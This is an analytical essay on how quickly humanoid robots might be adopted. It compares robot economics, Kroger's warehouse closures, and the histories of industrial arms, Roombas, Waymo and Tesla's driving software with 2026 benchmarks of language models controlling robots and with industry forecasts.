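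The supplier has to charge for the risks it takes on. To recover the price of a $300,000 robot with 10% interest, it would need about $6,600 a month if the robot lasted five years and about $14,400 if it lasted two. In the earlier example with quick repairs, the robot saves the factory about $6,600 a month after running costs, so even the five-year charge would leave nothing to pay for installation. For a $30,000 robot, the monthly charge would be about $660 over five years or $1,440 over two, far below the savings.

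Renting can therefore persuade cautious customers to try a robot, but it doesn't make a bad investment good. It can also slow a maker's growth. A maker that sells 100,000 robots at $30,000 each receives $3 billion right away, while one that rents them out has to finance building them and wait years to recover the money. Banks lend readily against cars because they know how long cars last and what used ones sell for. Humanoids have no such record yet, so lenders will probably charge higher interest.

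### Kroger's robotic warehouses

Kroger's closure of three of its eight robotic warehouses shows that automation can work without being profitable. Kroger had partnered with Ocado in 2018, according to Mistry's *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*.

When Kroger announced the closures in November 2025, it said its automated network was not meeting financial expectations (Kroger, 2025). It expected to write off about $2.6 billion and forecast that its changes to online shopping would improve operating profit by about $400 million in 2026. Kroger had already spent most of the money covered by the write-off, so it decided it was better off giving up these investments than running the warehouses.

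The main difficulty was the number of orders. A robotic warehouse costs nearly the same to own whether it's busy or half empty. As an invented example, suppose one costs $40 million a year. That is $10 per order with 4 million orders and $20 with 2 million. If a shopper hired through an app costs $15 per order, the warehouse is cheaper only at the higher volume. Tom Andersson of the research company STIQ makes the same point about order numbers in the Financial Times.

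Companies also have to predict that volume far in advance. Andersson says planning can take three years, and a company whose forecast is wrong is in trouble. Instacart and DoorDash shoppers are much less risky for Kroger, which can pay for more of them when orders rise and fewer when orders fall. Robots often compete with workers hired by the task, and comparing a robot's cost with a full-time wage leaves out that flexibility.

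Canceling a warehouse project early can also be expensive. Kroger later canceled a planned warehouse in Charlotte, North Carolina, and agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

Kroger kept five robotic warehouses open and said it would watch their performance, according to Newsday. It still wants automation in areas with many orders, and it plans to test smaller systems, which need less investment, inside busy stores. The Dutch online grocer Picnic has made progress with automated warehouses, and Walmart has invested in automation further up its supply chain. Over five years, Walmart's revenue grew by more than $150 billion while its workforce shrank slightly, although higher prices probably explain part of the revenue growth.

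Humanoids could reduce the risk that Kroger ran into because, as the Financial Times column points out, a company could add them gradually, without a huge investment at the start. A grocer could try five in one store and move them to another if orders fell. But it would have to pay for at least some of the integration again at the new store, and integration was the larger part of the cost in the example of the $30,000 robot.

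## Which robots have already spread, and how long did it take?

Humanoids are too new to have much of a sales history, but companies have sold other robots since 1961. The table's figures count machines, except those for Tesla, which count cars whose owners use its driving software.

| Robot | First product | Time to the first million | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | 1961 | about 47 years | 5 million in use |
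| Robot vacuums | 2001 | about 3 years | tens of millions sold |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | 2012, when Amazon bought their maker | 13 years | over 1 million |
| Pepper, a humanoid | 2014 | never | 27,000 made |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | 2020 | not yet | about 4,000 |
| Tesla's supervised driving software | 2020 | about 5 years | 1.74 million |

### Industrial arms

General Motors put the first industrial robot arm, the Unimate, to work in a New Jersey factory in 1961. It lifted hot castings out of a machine, a job that was dangerous for people and the same every time. Even so, its maker, Unimation, didn't turn a profit until 1975.

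Early robot arms were expensive and awkward to reprogram. From the 1970s, electric motors and microprocessors made them more precise and easier to control, and carmakers bought large numbers for welding and painting. Factories with short production runs mostly didn't buy them, because engineers had to fit each arm to its job and the savings on a small batch didn't cover the cost of that work. The number of arms in use passed a million only in the late 2000s.

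The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year. The first million took about 47 years. The next four million took about 17, during which the total grew roughly 10% a year. China contributed most to this faster growth, and in recent years it has installed more robots than all other countries combined.

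The number of robot arms in use rose by only about 410,000 in 2025, so nearly a third of the new arms offset retirements. The IFR doesn't count retirements directly but assumes that an arm works for 12 years.

### Robot vacuums

The Swedish company Electrolux began selling a robot vacuum in 2001 for well over $1,000, and few people bought it. A year later the American company iRobot released the Roomba for about $200. iRobot had sold a million of them by late 2004.

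The Roomba needed no installation. Customers bought it in an ordinary shop, charged it and pressed a button. Early models had no map of the room and wandered around until they had covered most of the floor. If one missed a corner, it would probably get there the next day, and if it got stuck under a sofa, the owner pulled it out. People could put up with many failures because each one did almost no harm.

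Cleaning and lawn-mowing robots are now a $10 billion market that should double within five years, according to Epoch AI. Epoch sees their popularity, despite their narrow abilities, as a sign that many people would want a robot for other repetitive chores. That seems right, but the evidence comes from robots that cost a few hundred dollars. 1X's NEO costs about a hundred times as much as the first Roomba, weighs 30 kilograms and can fall over.

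### Warehouse robots

Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012 and announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. Kiva's machines are flat carts that drive under a shelf, lift it and carry it to a worker, who stays in one place and picks out the items. The carts follow markers on the floor, in an area that people normally stay out of. Most of Amazon's robots have limited autonomy, as Epoch AI points out, but that is enough in a building like this.

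Amazon also owns the buildings and the software that assigns the work, so it has no outside customer to persuade. Its million robots are spread over a little more than 300 sites, an average of about 3,300 per site. One integration project can therefore cover thousands of robots, while a factory that tries out two humanoids has to do much of the same integration work for just those two. When one of Amazon's robots breaks down, another takes over its shelf.

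Other companies are buying such robots too. Staples Canada, which sells office supplies, replaced the conveyors in its largest warehouse with robots, according to Epoch AI. That warehouse handles nearly half of its online orders.

Makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024, according to the IFR. The largest group was 117,000 transport and logistics robots, about seven times the number of humanoids Counterpoint counted that year.

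### Pepper

SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, launched the humanoid Pepper in 2014. The robot was about four feet tall, moved on wheels and could talk, gesture and show information on a chest-mounted tablet. SoftBank, Alibaba and Foxconn invested hundreds of millions in the project. SoftBank halted production in 2021 after making only 27,000 robots, according to the Financial Times' *AI does not mean the robots are coming*.

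The 2024 column predicts that investors in the new humanoids will be just as disappointed. It argues that the main obstacles are physical, such as motors that break down and the lack of touch and smell, and that AI doesn't remove them.

Those obstacles are real, but Pepper is weak evidence for them because it had little useful work to do. It couldn't clean or carry things. A shop could buy one as an attraction, but it probably had no reason to buy a second once customers had got used to the first.

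Makers shipped more humanoids in the first nine months of 2026 than SoftBank made Peppers in seven years. But like Pepper, many of the new robots greet visitors, perform or are used in laboratories, and Pepper's history suggests that this kind of demand can disappear.

The column also predicts that AI will change existing machines, especially cars, long before it produces useful androids. By late 2026, there was a lot of evidence about cars.

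### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Google started the project in 2009. Waymo first carried members of the public in a Phoenix test program in 2017 and offered them driverless rides there in 2020, according to Automotive Fleet's *Waymo Offers Driverless Rides in San Francisco*.

Waymo took about five years to launch its self-driving taxi service to the public in San Francisco. It began driving there in 2019 without passengers, to map the city and learn its hilly, crowded streets, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Brings Self-Driving Taxis to San Francisco*. It then took passengers with a safety driver on board, moved on to driverless rides for employees in 2022, and opened the service to everyone in 2024.

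Waymo now follows a fixed routine for entering a new city. According to its paper *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), it compares the software's driving there with an established baseline, adjusts the software to local conditions, and checks the result on the road and in simulation. A specialist sits behind the wheel during this stage. Waymo then offers driverless rides, first to employees, then to people on a waiting list, and finally to anyone with the app.

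| City | Driverless, employees only | Invited riders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | late 2025 | February 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
| Houston | late 2025 | February 2026 | August 20, 2026 |
| Nashville | – | April 2026 | June 25, 2026 |
| San Diego and Tampa | about July 2026 | September 1, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |

Waymo entered five cities in 2025, including Dallas and Houston. In most of them, it had started driving with a supervisor in the car that May, according to Fast Company (2025), and the whole process took about 15 months. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo took only about three months to go from employee rides to a fully open service. These dates come mostly from Waymo's own posts and its *From the road* (2026).

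Waymo says that each new city has fewer peculiarities that are new to its software. The company is describing its own product, but the dates support its claim.

Waymo needs more than better software to expand. It also has to bring cars to each city, with staff to clean and charge them and others to help them remotely. Before Waymo opened in Denver, dozens of its new vans had carried employees around for more than a month, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

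Waymo also needs permission to operate. It planned to start commercial rides in London in September 2026, but the authorities hadn't issued a permit by the middle of that month, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). In October, Waymo was still only testing in London.

### How fast is Waymo growing?

Waymo provided more than 100,000 rides a week in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Sacra puts the figure at about 200,000 in early 2025 and 450,000 by December 2025. By October 2026 it was over half a million, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

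Waymo's rides more than quadrupled in 14 months and then seem to have grown much more slowly, even though the company expanded from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities in September. "Over half a million" is an imprecise figure, so rides may have grown somewhat more than it suggests. *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*, in Technology Magazine, reports that co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana expected a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but Waymo looked unlikely to reach that target.

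California has better data because Waymo must report its rides to the state's utilities regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in September, a record but only 8% above the previous peak in April. If the national total was close to half a million, California still supplied about 70% of it, and the newer cities added little.

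In July and August, California rides fell to about 288,000 a week. Hubbard links the dip to Waymo's pause in freeway driving, which lasted more than two months. Every Waymo car runs the same software, so an improvement or a problem can affect the whole fleet at once.

The cars also drove 47.9% of their California miles without passengers in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been getting ready for new areas, or that they may have been badly spread out after the freeway pause. Only the first explanation would suggest a lasting limit on growth.

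Remote staff still help the cars, and handled 161,824 stops in California in the quarter, about one for every 25 rides. Hubbard notes that the need for help rises with miles driven, so miles driven without passengers also take staff time.

Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf, up from 1,500 in May 2025 (CBT News, *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*). Each car does roughly 18 rides a day, so a million rides a week would take about 8,000 cars, the fleet Waymo reportedly wants by the end of 2026. It reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The fleet grew by about 6% a month between May 2025 and October 2026, and would have to grow by about 12% a month to reach 20,000 on time.

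Waymo raised $16 billion in February and took out a $5 billion loan in October. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. The division has other businesses too, but Waymo very probably still loses money six years after its first public driverless rides. A company without such a rich parent could hardly have kept going for so long.

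Safety hasn't held Waymo back lately. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says the conclusion is stronger because the results are consistent across places. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 220 million miles would take 11 million hours, about 170 times as many as Agility's humanoids have worked.

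### Was Tesla's driving software a sudden rollout?

Tesla, by contrast, sells cars to ordinary drivers and sends them software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and follows a route. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

In October 2020 Tesla sent a test version of its Full Self-Driving software to a small group of owners. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, it offered the software to everyone in North America who had paid for it, and by January about 400,000 drivers had it. In spring 2024 Tesla gave about 1.8 million cars a free month of the software, and Musk said soon afterwards that around half of the owners had tried it. This is the closest example here to a ChatGPT moment. Tesla could reach more than a million cars within weeks because customers already owned them.

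Paid use has grown more slowly. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to 苏. That is about one in six of the cars it has ever delivered, or slightly more excluding scrapped cars.

Growth now comes largely from new cars. Stumpf reports in *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* that more than 75% of Tesla's North American deliveries in the third quarter included an FSD subscription, up from 55% in the second. At $99 a month, some buyers may cancel later, and these figures don't show how many do.

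Regulators also slow the software's spread. European countries approve it one at a time, and drivers can use it in nine EU countries, four of them listed as new. It has more than 100,000 users there.

Tesla's older cars are another limit on how fast self-driving can spread. On its October earnings call, the company promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027 but skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading the computer in its older models (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). If those cars need new computers, mechanics will have to install them one by one.

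The supervision matters most when comparing Tesla with a robot, because the car's owner does it for free. Tesla's service without a supervisor in the car is still small. Its driverless taxis had driven a total of about 2 million miles by the end of September, while Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles every week.

Tesla's driver-supervised software spread quickly, while Waymo's driverless service has spread city by city. Tesla has not yet shown that it can make over a million cars driverless as quickly as it sent them the software.

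### How do other technologies compare?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries, from steamships to the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay was shorter for newer technologies.

The 45-year figure is the average time a technology takes to reach a country at all, and it includes many poor countries. The delay for robots comes later, because rich countries start using them soon after their invention but take decades to use many. The trend toward faster adoption is more relevant to robots. A humanoid maker can use global suppliers and shipping that Unimation didn't have, and news of a useful robot would spread worldwide in a day.

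*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, a 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, is closer to the choice a factory manager faces. It tracked 12 inventions, such as diesel locomotives and coal-mining machines, through four American industries. On average, an invention took nearly eight years to spread from the first large firm to half of the large firms. The fastest took less than a year and the slowest took 15 years.

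Mansfield found that inventions spread faster when they were more profitable and when they cost less relative to a firm's size. By both measures, a $30,000 humanoid that pays for itself in a year should spread faster than a $300,000 one that wears out before it pays for itself. Judging by Mansfield's evidence, the cheaper robot might still need several years to reach half of the large firms in an industry.

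To meet the forecast TechNode cited, humanoid shipments would have to grow every year until 2030 about as fast as Tesla's subscriptions grew in the past year. Tesla doesn't have to build or install anything for a new subscriber who already owns a suitable car.

### Are the successful robots a fair guide?

Most of the robots that have spread do one job in a place that suits them. An arm welds the same joint, a vacuum stays on the floor, and Amazon's carts drive around buildings designed for them. Their history could therefore be a misleading guide to how quickly general-purpose robots will spread, and it isn't obvious whether those would spread faster or slower.

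A list of well-known robots may overstate a new robot's chances, because people remember the Roomba and forget the robots that failed. In 2012 the American company Rethink Robotics launched Baxter, a two-armed robot that sold for about $22,000. Workers could teach it a new task by moving its arms, and the company wanted small factories to use it for many different jobs. Baxter would have looked promising on price and ease of use, but it was too slow and imprecise for much of that work, and Rethink closed in 2018.

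Mansfield's average has the same problem, because he studied only inventions that firms did eventually adopt.

But the history may also be too discouraging. A narrow robot can sell only to people who need its one job done, and each new job requires a new machine or more engineering. If one humanoid could do ten jobs, makers could sell it to many more buyers and spread its development cost over all of them.

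It is unclear how large that extra demand would be in factories. Epoch AI describes one view that manufacturers have already divided their work between specialized machines and people, leaving few jobs that better robot hands alone would automate. The opposite view is that cheaper, more flexible robots would bring automation to small firms that can't afford a custom production line. Baxter's makers held the second view, and their failure doesn't refute it because the robot wasn't good enough to test it.

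No robot in this history was both general-purpose and good at its work. The arms, vacuums and warehouse carts did narrow tasks well. Pepper and Baxter were meant to be flexible but weren't good at much. Self-driving cars come closest, because although driving is a single skill, they have to do it on open streets among unpredictable people. Google and Waymo took 11 years from the start of the project to offer public driverless rides, and another six to reach 4,000 cars.

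## Could a better AI model set off a sudden rollout?

Google and Waymo needed 17 years to get about 4,000 driverless taxis onto the road, but some robot makers expect general-purpose robots to spread much faster. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in October 2026 that humanoids could have their ChatGPT moment within a year or two (China Daily, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*, 2026). Wang thinks GPT-7, a general AI model that OpenAI is due to release in 2027, could bring this about.

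Wang Xingxing was more cautious on August 20, when he put the "ChatGPT moment" for robots two to three years away at best and five to ten at worst. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Unitree tried GPT-6 on its robots with good results, and Wang now calls "not believing in AI enough" his biggest mistake of the past decade or so.

### The case for a sudden rollout

In the optimistic scenario, one model learns to control many kinds of robot, much as ChatGPT's model answers many kinds of question. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, points out that AI agents can in principle work with any digital tool. The same may soon be true of any robot with an internet connection.

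If such a model appeared, cheap robots would already be available to use it. Unitree's humanoids sell for under $25,000 on average, and there may be more humanoids than shipment counts suggest. Ke Jixin, a Chinese vice-minister of industry, said in July that China had built more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and would build over 100,000 in the full year, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026). Counterpoint counted only about 22,000 shipments worldwide in the same six months. The ministry may define humanoids more broadly, or manufacturers may not have shipped many of the robots yet.

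Then a company releases a model that can do useful work in places that were not in its training data. Robot owners download it, and robots that used to dance at shop openings start stocking shelves. Buyers who had been waiting place orders, higher production brings prices down, and the additional robots record data to train the next model.

All of this assumes that AI is the main thing holding robots back. The Scientific American article on humanoids in the real world blames their rarity on a lack of physical intuition rather than a lack of hardware. But Tesla's and XPeng's trouble with robot hands suggests that hardware is at least part of the problem.

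### Language models that steer robots

Until recently, developers used large language models mainly to plan a robot's work. In 2022, Google's SayCan system broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag", and other software moved the robot (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). In 2023, Google trained a language model that could also process images on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it could output the gripper's movements itself. The largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands per second.

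GPT-6 Astra impressed roboticists because it can choose exact gripper positions even though it is a general model. In one demonstration, an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it had painted a good likeness by its fifth attempt.

For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran a more systematic test. It gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts in different scenes and could save notes and code. It then had to do the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, and only its saved files to help.

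OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, in 41.

Astra's results depended heavily on the task. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, which account for 40 of its 61 successes. No model, including Astra, finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. Astra succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts at the other five tasks, which were making a chess move, putting a box on a shelf, putting a dish in a dishwasher, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. All nine models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts.

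A simulated robot doesn't overheat, and its tendons don't stretch. Simulators are also least accurate when a hand touches something, so a real G1 might do better or worse at the dishwasher task. The tasks were short, too. The dishwasher test involved only one dish, while a household robot would have to load a whole dishwasher.

### Tests on real robots

Progress on physical robots has been just as fast. XDOF, a company that builds infrastructure for robot developers, tests models on a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 attempts at the T-shirt task.

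XDOF expects this test to become too easy for models soon. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 points on Artificial Analysis' own test, which uses a physical robot arm, and Artificial Analysis is already adding harder tasks to it (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

General models are still weak at complicated handling. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from 新智元, describes RoboColiseum, a simulated contest between slightly older models. The general models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to a specialized model called Paimon at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot easily, so it evidently could make the right movement but had not known which one to choose.

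Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly. They do much better when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained, and they can't yet control humanoids without one. A general model meant to run many kinds of robot may therefore need a separate balance controller for each type of body.

### Can a general model work fast and cheaply enough?

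GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, according to Williams. That is fine for painting a bridge but too slow for catching a glass that starts to slip. The model is also too big to run on the robot itself, so the robot would need a smaller one when its internet connection fails. "Currently it's not very useful," Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams.

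Playground, which ranks models that control robots, reports results from a benchmark with real robots in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model fees.

Those averages include failed attempts, so a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50. A robot working without a break would therefore cost $230 an hour in model fees, compared with $30 an hour for the worker in the earlier payback example.

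Playground projects that if progress continues at the pace since September, the best model will complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, for about $12 each. The cost per completed task would fall because fewer attempts would fail. Each attempt would cost as much as before. The robot would be reliable enough for some jobs but would still cost more than seven times as much per hour as the worker.

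Model prices are falling, though. OpenAI charges 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than it did for GPT-6 Astra two and a half months earlier. The price would have to fall by about 98% to get from $230 an hour to $4, which is the entire running cost in the payback example. If it halved every six months, that would take about three years.

Developers could get there sooner by using the large model to train smaller ones. Williams expects roboticists to have Astra create simulated environments and training data, which could improve the small models that robots carry on board. The large model's heavy computation would then be needed only during training, not every time a robot picks up a cup.

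### How large is the data shortage?

Chatbots learned from enormous amounts of text already on the internet, but there is no similar store of recordings of robots at work. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees this as a main reason robots lag behind chatbots. Mindplex's *The challenges in advancing humanoid robots* (2025) contrasts his view with the predictions of Musk and Huang.

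If a chatbot learned from 10 trillion words, a person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 76,000 years to read the same text.

Tesla's planned practice fleet would be a serious attempt to catch up. Practicing 20 hours a day, 10,000 Optimus robots would collect 73 million hours a year, or about 8,300 years of experience. They would match the chatbot's reading time in about nine years, and 20,000 robots would match it in under five. If breakdowns kept 36% of the robots out of action, as in the earlier example, 10,000 robots would need about 14 years.

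An hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of robot practice. A robot's cameras record far more data than a page of text contains, but much of it is repetitive, especially if the robots practice in the same few buildings. Robots also don't have to start from scratch, because developers can build on a model that has already learned about the world from text and video.

Money can probably reduce the shortage of training data. At $30,000 each, 10,000 robots would cost $300 million, a small part of the roughly $20 billion Tesla plans to invest in 2026. Video of people is cheaper still. If 10,000 people wore cameras for a 2,000-hour working year, they would record 20 million hours, 20 times as much as Dyna used for DYNA-2.

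Developers can combine several kinds of data. In 胡 (2026), *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*, Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robot company Sharpa, describes recordings of people as the "seed" of a robot's intelligence. The robot then practices in simulation and finally corrects its mistakes in the real world. Wang Xingxing thinks data from real robots is still crucial for the last few centimeters of a movement, which often decide whether it succeeds.

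Robots at work could supply that data. Sharpa, whose robot makes ice cream in a Dairy Queen shop in Shanghai, plans to place 30,000 robots in restaurants, shops and hotels. If each worked ten hours a day, they would record about 110 million hours a year, more than Tesla's 10,000 practicing robots, and in more varied places. But Sharpa has to get those robots accepted and working first, so this source of data will grow no faster than the rollout.

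Other useful data exists but isn't available. Wang Jian, head of the Chinese research institute Zhejiang Lab, urged manufacturers such as Haier and Schneider Electric to share their industrial data with robot companies. Many manufacturers will hesitate, because recordings of a production line can reveal how they make their products.

### Will today's methods be enough?

More data will help only if the learning methods can use it. Rodney Brooks doubts that these methods will produce a skilled humanoid. He co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba was widely adopted, and Rethink Robotics, whose Baxter was not.

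Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity despite the large sums invested in them. People rely heavily on touch when they use their hands, and the videos robots learn from don't record touch.

Some evidence weakens Brooks's argument. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% success on the Robot Olympics, a set of household tasks. The roboticist who devised the tasks had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but the robots did both with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. The result doesn't refute Brooks, because a robot that succeeds half the time may still need touch to become reliable.

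Brooks (2026) also warns, in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, that a successful method can stop producing breakthroughs. His example is steam power, which transformed mining, factories, shipping and railways in turn but proved to be the wrong technology for airplanes. Neural networks could likewise reach their limits before they solve robotics, and a replacement might take decades.

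That is possible, but people kept finding new uses for steam for nearly 200 years, and Brooks himself says nobody knows how far current methods will go. XDOF's results show no sign that the limit is near. Robots made no measurable progress on Playground's precision tasks in the year to August, but over the next three months the leading model's odds of beating a rival on them rose 21-fold.

Brooks's argument about adoption is stronger. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) points out that software costs nothing to copy but still usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Hardware takes longer. ChatGPT is an exception, but people could use it without their employers reorganizing anything, which isn't possible with a robot on a production line.

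Hans Peter Brondmo led Everyday Robotics, a seven-year project that Google's parent company Alphabet closed in 2023. A year later, he wrote that AI-powered robots would take much longer than Silicon Valley promised, according to Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024). Robots' AI models have since improved more than many roboticists expected, but general-purpose robots are still rare in workplaces.

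### What if a perfect model came out tomorrow?

Suppose a company released a model that did every physical task as well and as fast as a person, ran cheaply on the robot's own computer and needed hardly any setup.

In the earlier payback example, the robot worked at half human speed and cost $50,000 to install. At full human speed, and with installation costing $10,000, the $300,000 robot would pay for itself in about 1.7 years of near-constant work instead of 4.4. The $30,000 robot would take about 11 weeks instead of a year. Almost every employer with suitable work would want one.

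If a better model caused a surge in demand for robots, makers couldn't meet it, because the model wouldn't increase the capacity to make gears. Buyers would probably face a long waiting list and higher prices. If all of the roughly 54,000 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 worked 20 hours a day, they could do the work of about 190,000 full-time employees. The real figure would be lower, because many of these robots are small and run for only a few hours on a charge.

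The robots would also have to last long enough to pay for themselves. Even with the perfect model, the $300,000 robot needs about 12,000 working hours to do so, almost ten times the total running time of the BMW trial. A good model may reduce wear on the joints, but if it makes the robot useful enough to run around the clock, the parts wear out in fewer months.

A better model might make batteries a bigger problem. 1X's NEO uses about 210 watts on average. If the model needed a computer that drew another 100 watts, NEO's four-hour battery would last about 2.7 hours.

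A better model could detect people more reliably and plan safer movements, but the maker would still need evidence of that, and a legged robot would still fall if it lost power. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids change beds and bring residents water for their pills. They think such a future depends on progress in safety, and a frail resident is a much harder case than a trained factory worker.

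The fastest rollout would probably involve ordinary robot arms. Factories install more than 600,000 a year, about 12 times the number of humanoids that makers expected to ship in 2026, and the supply chains already exist. Most of the 5 million arms in use already have a job, which limits how many could take on new work. An arm that welds all day has no spare hours, and a new task often requires a different gripper, a camera and a new safety assessment. A model that made new arms easy to set up could bring them to small firms that could never afford the engineering.

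### Could AI improve the hardware too?

A robot that can work around its own faults breaks down less often. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues showed in *Robots that can adapt like animals* that a six-legged robot with a damaged leg could find a new way to walk in under two minutes. It tried gaits it had learned in simulation until one worked.

The hypothetical humanoid with 40 actuators breaks down every 1,250 hours on average if every actuator is essential. If the model could work around a failure in any of 30 of them, leaving only ten essential, the average would rise to 5,000 hours. This assumes that the other faults are repaired at regular services, since they would otherwise accumulate. However, a two-legged robot has fewer ways to compensate than a six-legged one, and it can't walk with a failed knee.

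AI can also help engineers design better parts by comparing thousands of gear shapes or tendon routes in simulation and suggesting which ones to build. Engineers still have to test whether the best candidate lasts, and a 10,000-hour wear test takes about 14 months of nonstop running unless they overload the part to speed up the wear.

If AI speeds up engineering in general, it could also help companies design factories, find suppliers and train technicians. That would raise the growth rates assumed earlier, and it is the best reason not to treat past adoption speeds as a limit. The first signs would be shorter waits for gears and faster construction of production lines, well before robots became common.

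Wang Xingxing hopes for something similar in software, with AI writing the code, training the robot models and installing them, while people only score the results. He says this is still at a primitive stage in robotics, where human engineers do most of the training and debugging.

### What exactly are people forecasting?

Many recent forecasts of a ChatGPT moment concern what robots will be able to do. Reuters' *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) quotes the head of a Chinese robot-AI company who expects humanoids to do most general tasks from spoken instructions as early as 2027, but to become useful in homes much later. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Announces Humanoid Robot Debut For 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to show its humanoid in public in 2027, also years before it would sell one for the home. Brooks, in *Five new technology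 predictions for the next decade*, expects robots' dexterity to stay far below that of human hands beyond 2036.

| Who, and when | Stake | Date | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xingxing, October 2026 | Founder of Unitree, which sells humanoids | 2027 or 2028 | Robots do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings |
| Head of a Chinese robot-AI company, September 2026 | Develops robot models | As early as 2027 | Humanoids do most general tasks on spoken instructions |
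| Sam Altman, October 2026 | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2027 | First public demonstration of OpenAI's humanoid |
| Playground, November 2026 | Evaluates robot models | Late 2027, if the recent pace holds | Best model completes nine in ten of a benchmark's hardest tasks |
| Wang He, July 2026 | Founder of Galbot, which sells robots | End of 2028 | 70% to 80% success on tasks the model never trained for |
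| Smart Analytics Global and IDC, 2026 | Sell market research | 2030 | About half a million humanoids shipped a year |
| Rodney Brooks, 2025 | Co-founder of Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots | Not before 2036 | Robots' hands come close to human dexterity |

Several of these forecasts could come true together. Robots could pass Wang Xingxing's test in 2028, and makers could ship half a million humanoids in 2030. Wang's threshold is lower than many jobs require. The parts-moving robot in the earlier example had to succeed more than 86% of the time before it saved any labor.

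Wang Xingxing has a clear financial stake, since Unitree's shares rose 460% on their first day of trading in August. Unitree makes most of its money from robot bodies, so it would gain if OpenAI solved the AI problem, while companies that have spent years training their own robot models would lose part of their advantage. But Unitree would then depend on OpenAI as a supplier, and OpenAI is building its own humanoid.

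### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2025, Huang said the "ChatGPT moment" for robots was "just around the corner", but he gave no date and didn't specify an event, so nobody can say exactly when his prediction fails. Nearly two years later, robots have not had anything like ChatGPT's growth. Musk set a target of 5,000 Optimus robots for 2025, which Tesla had abandoned by October.

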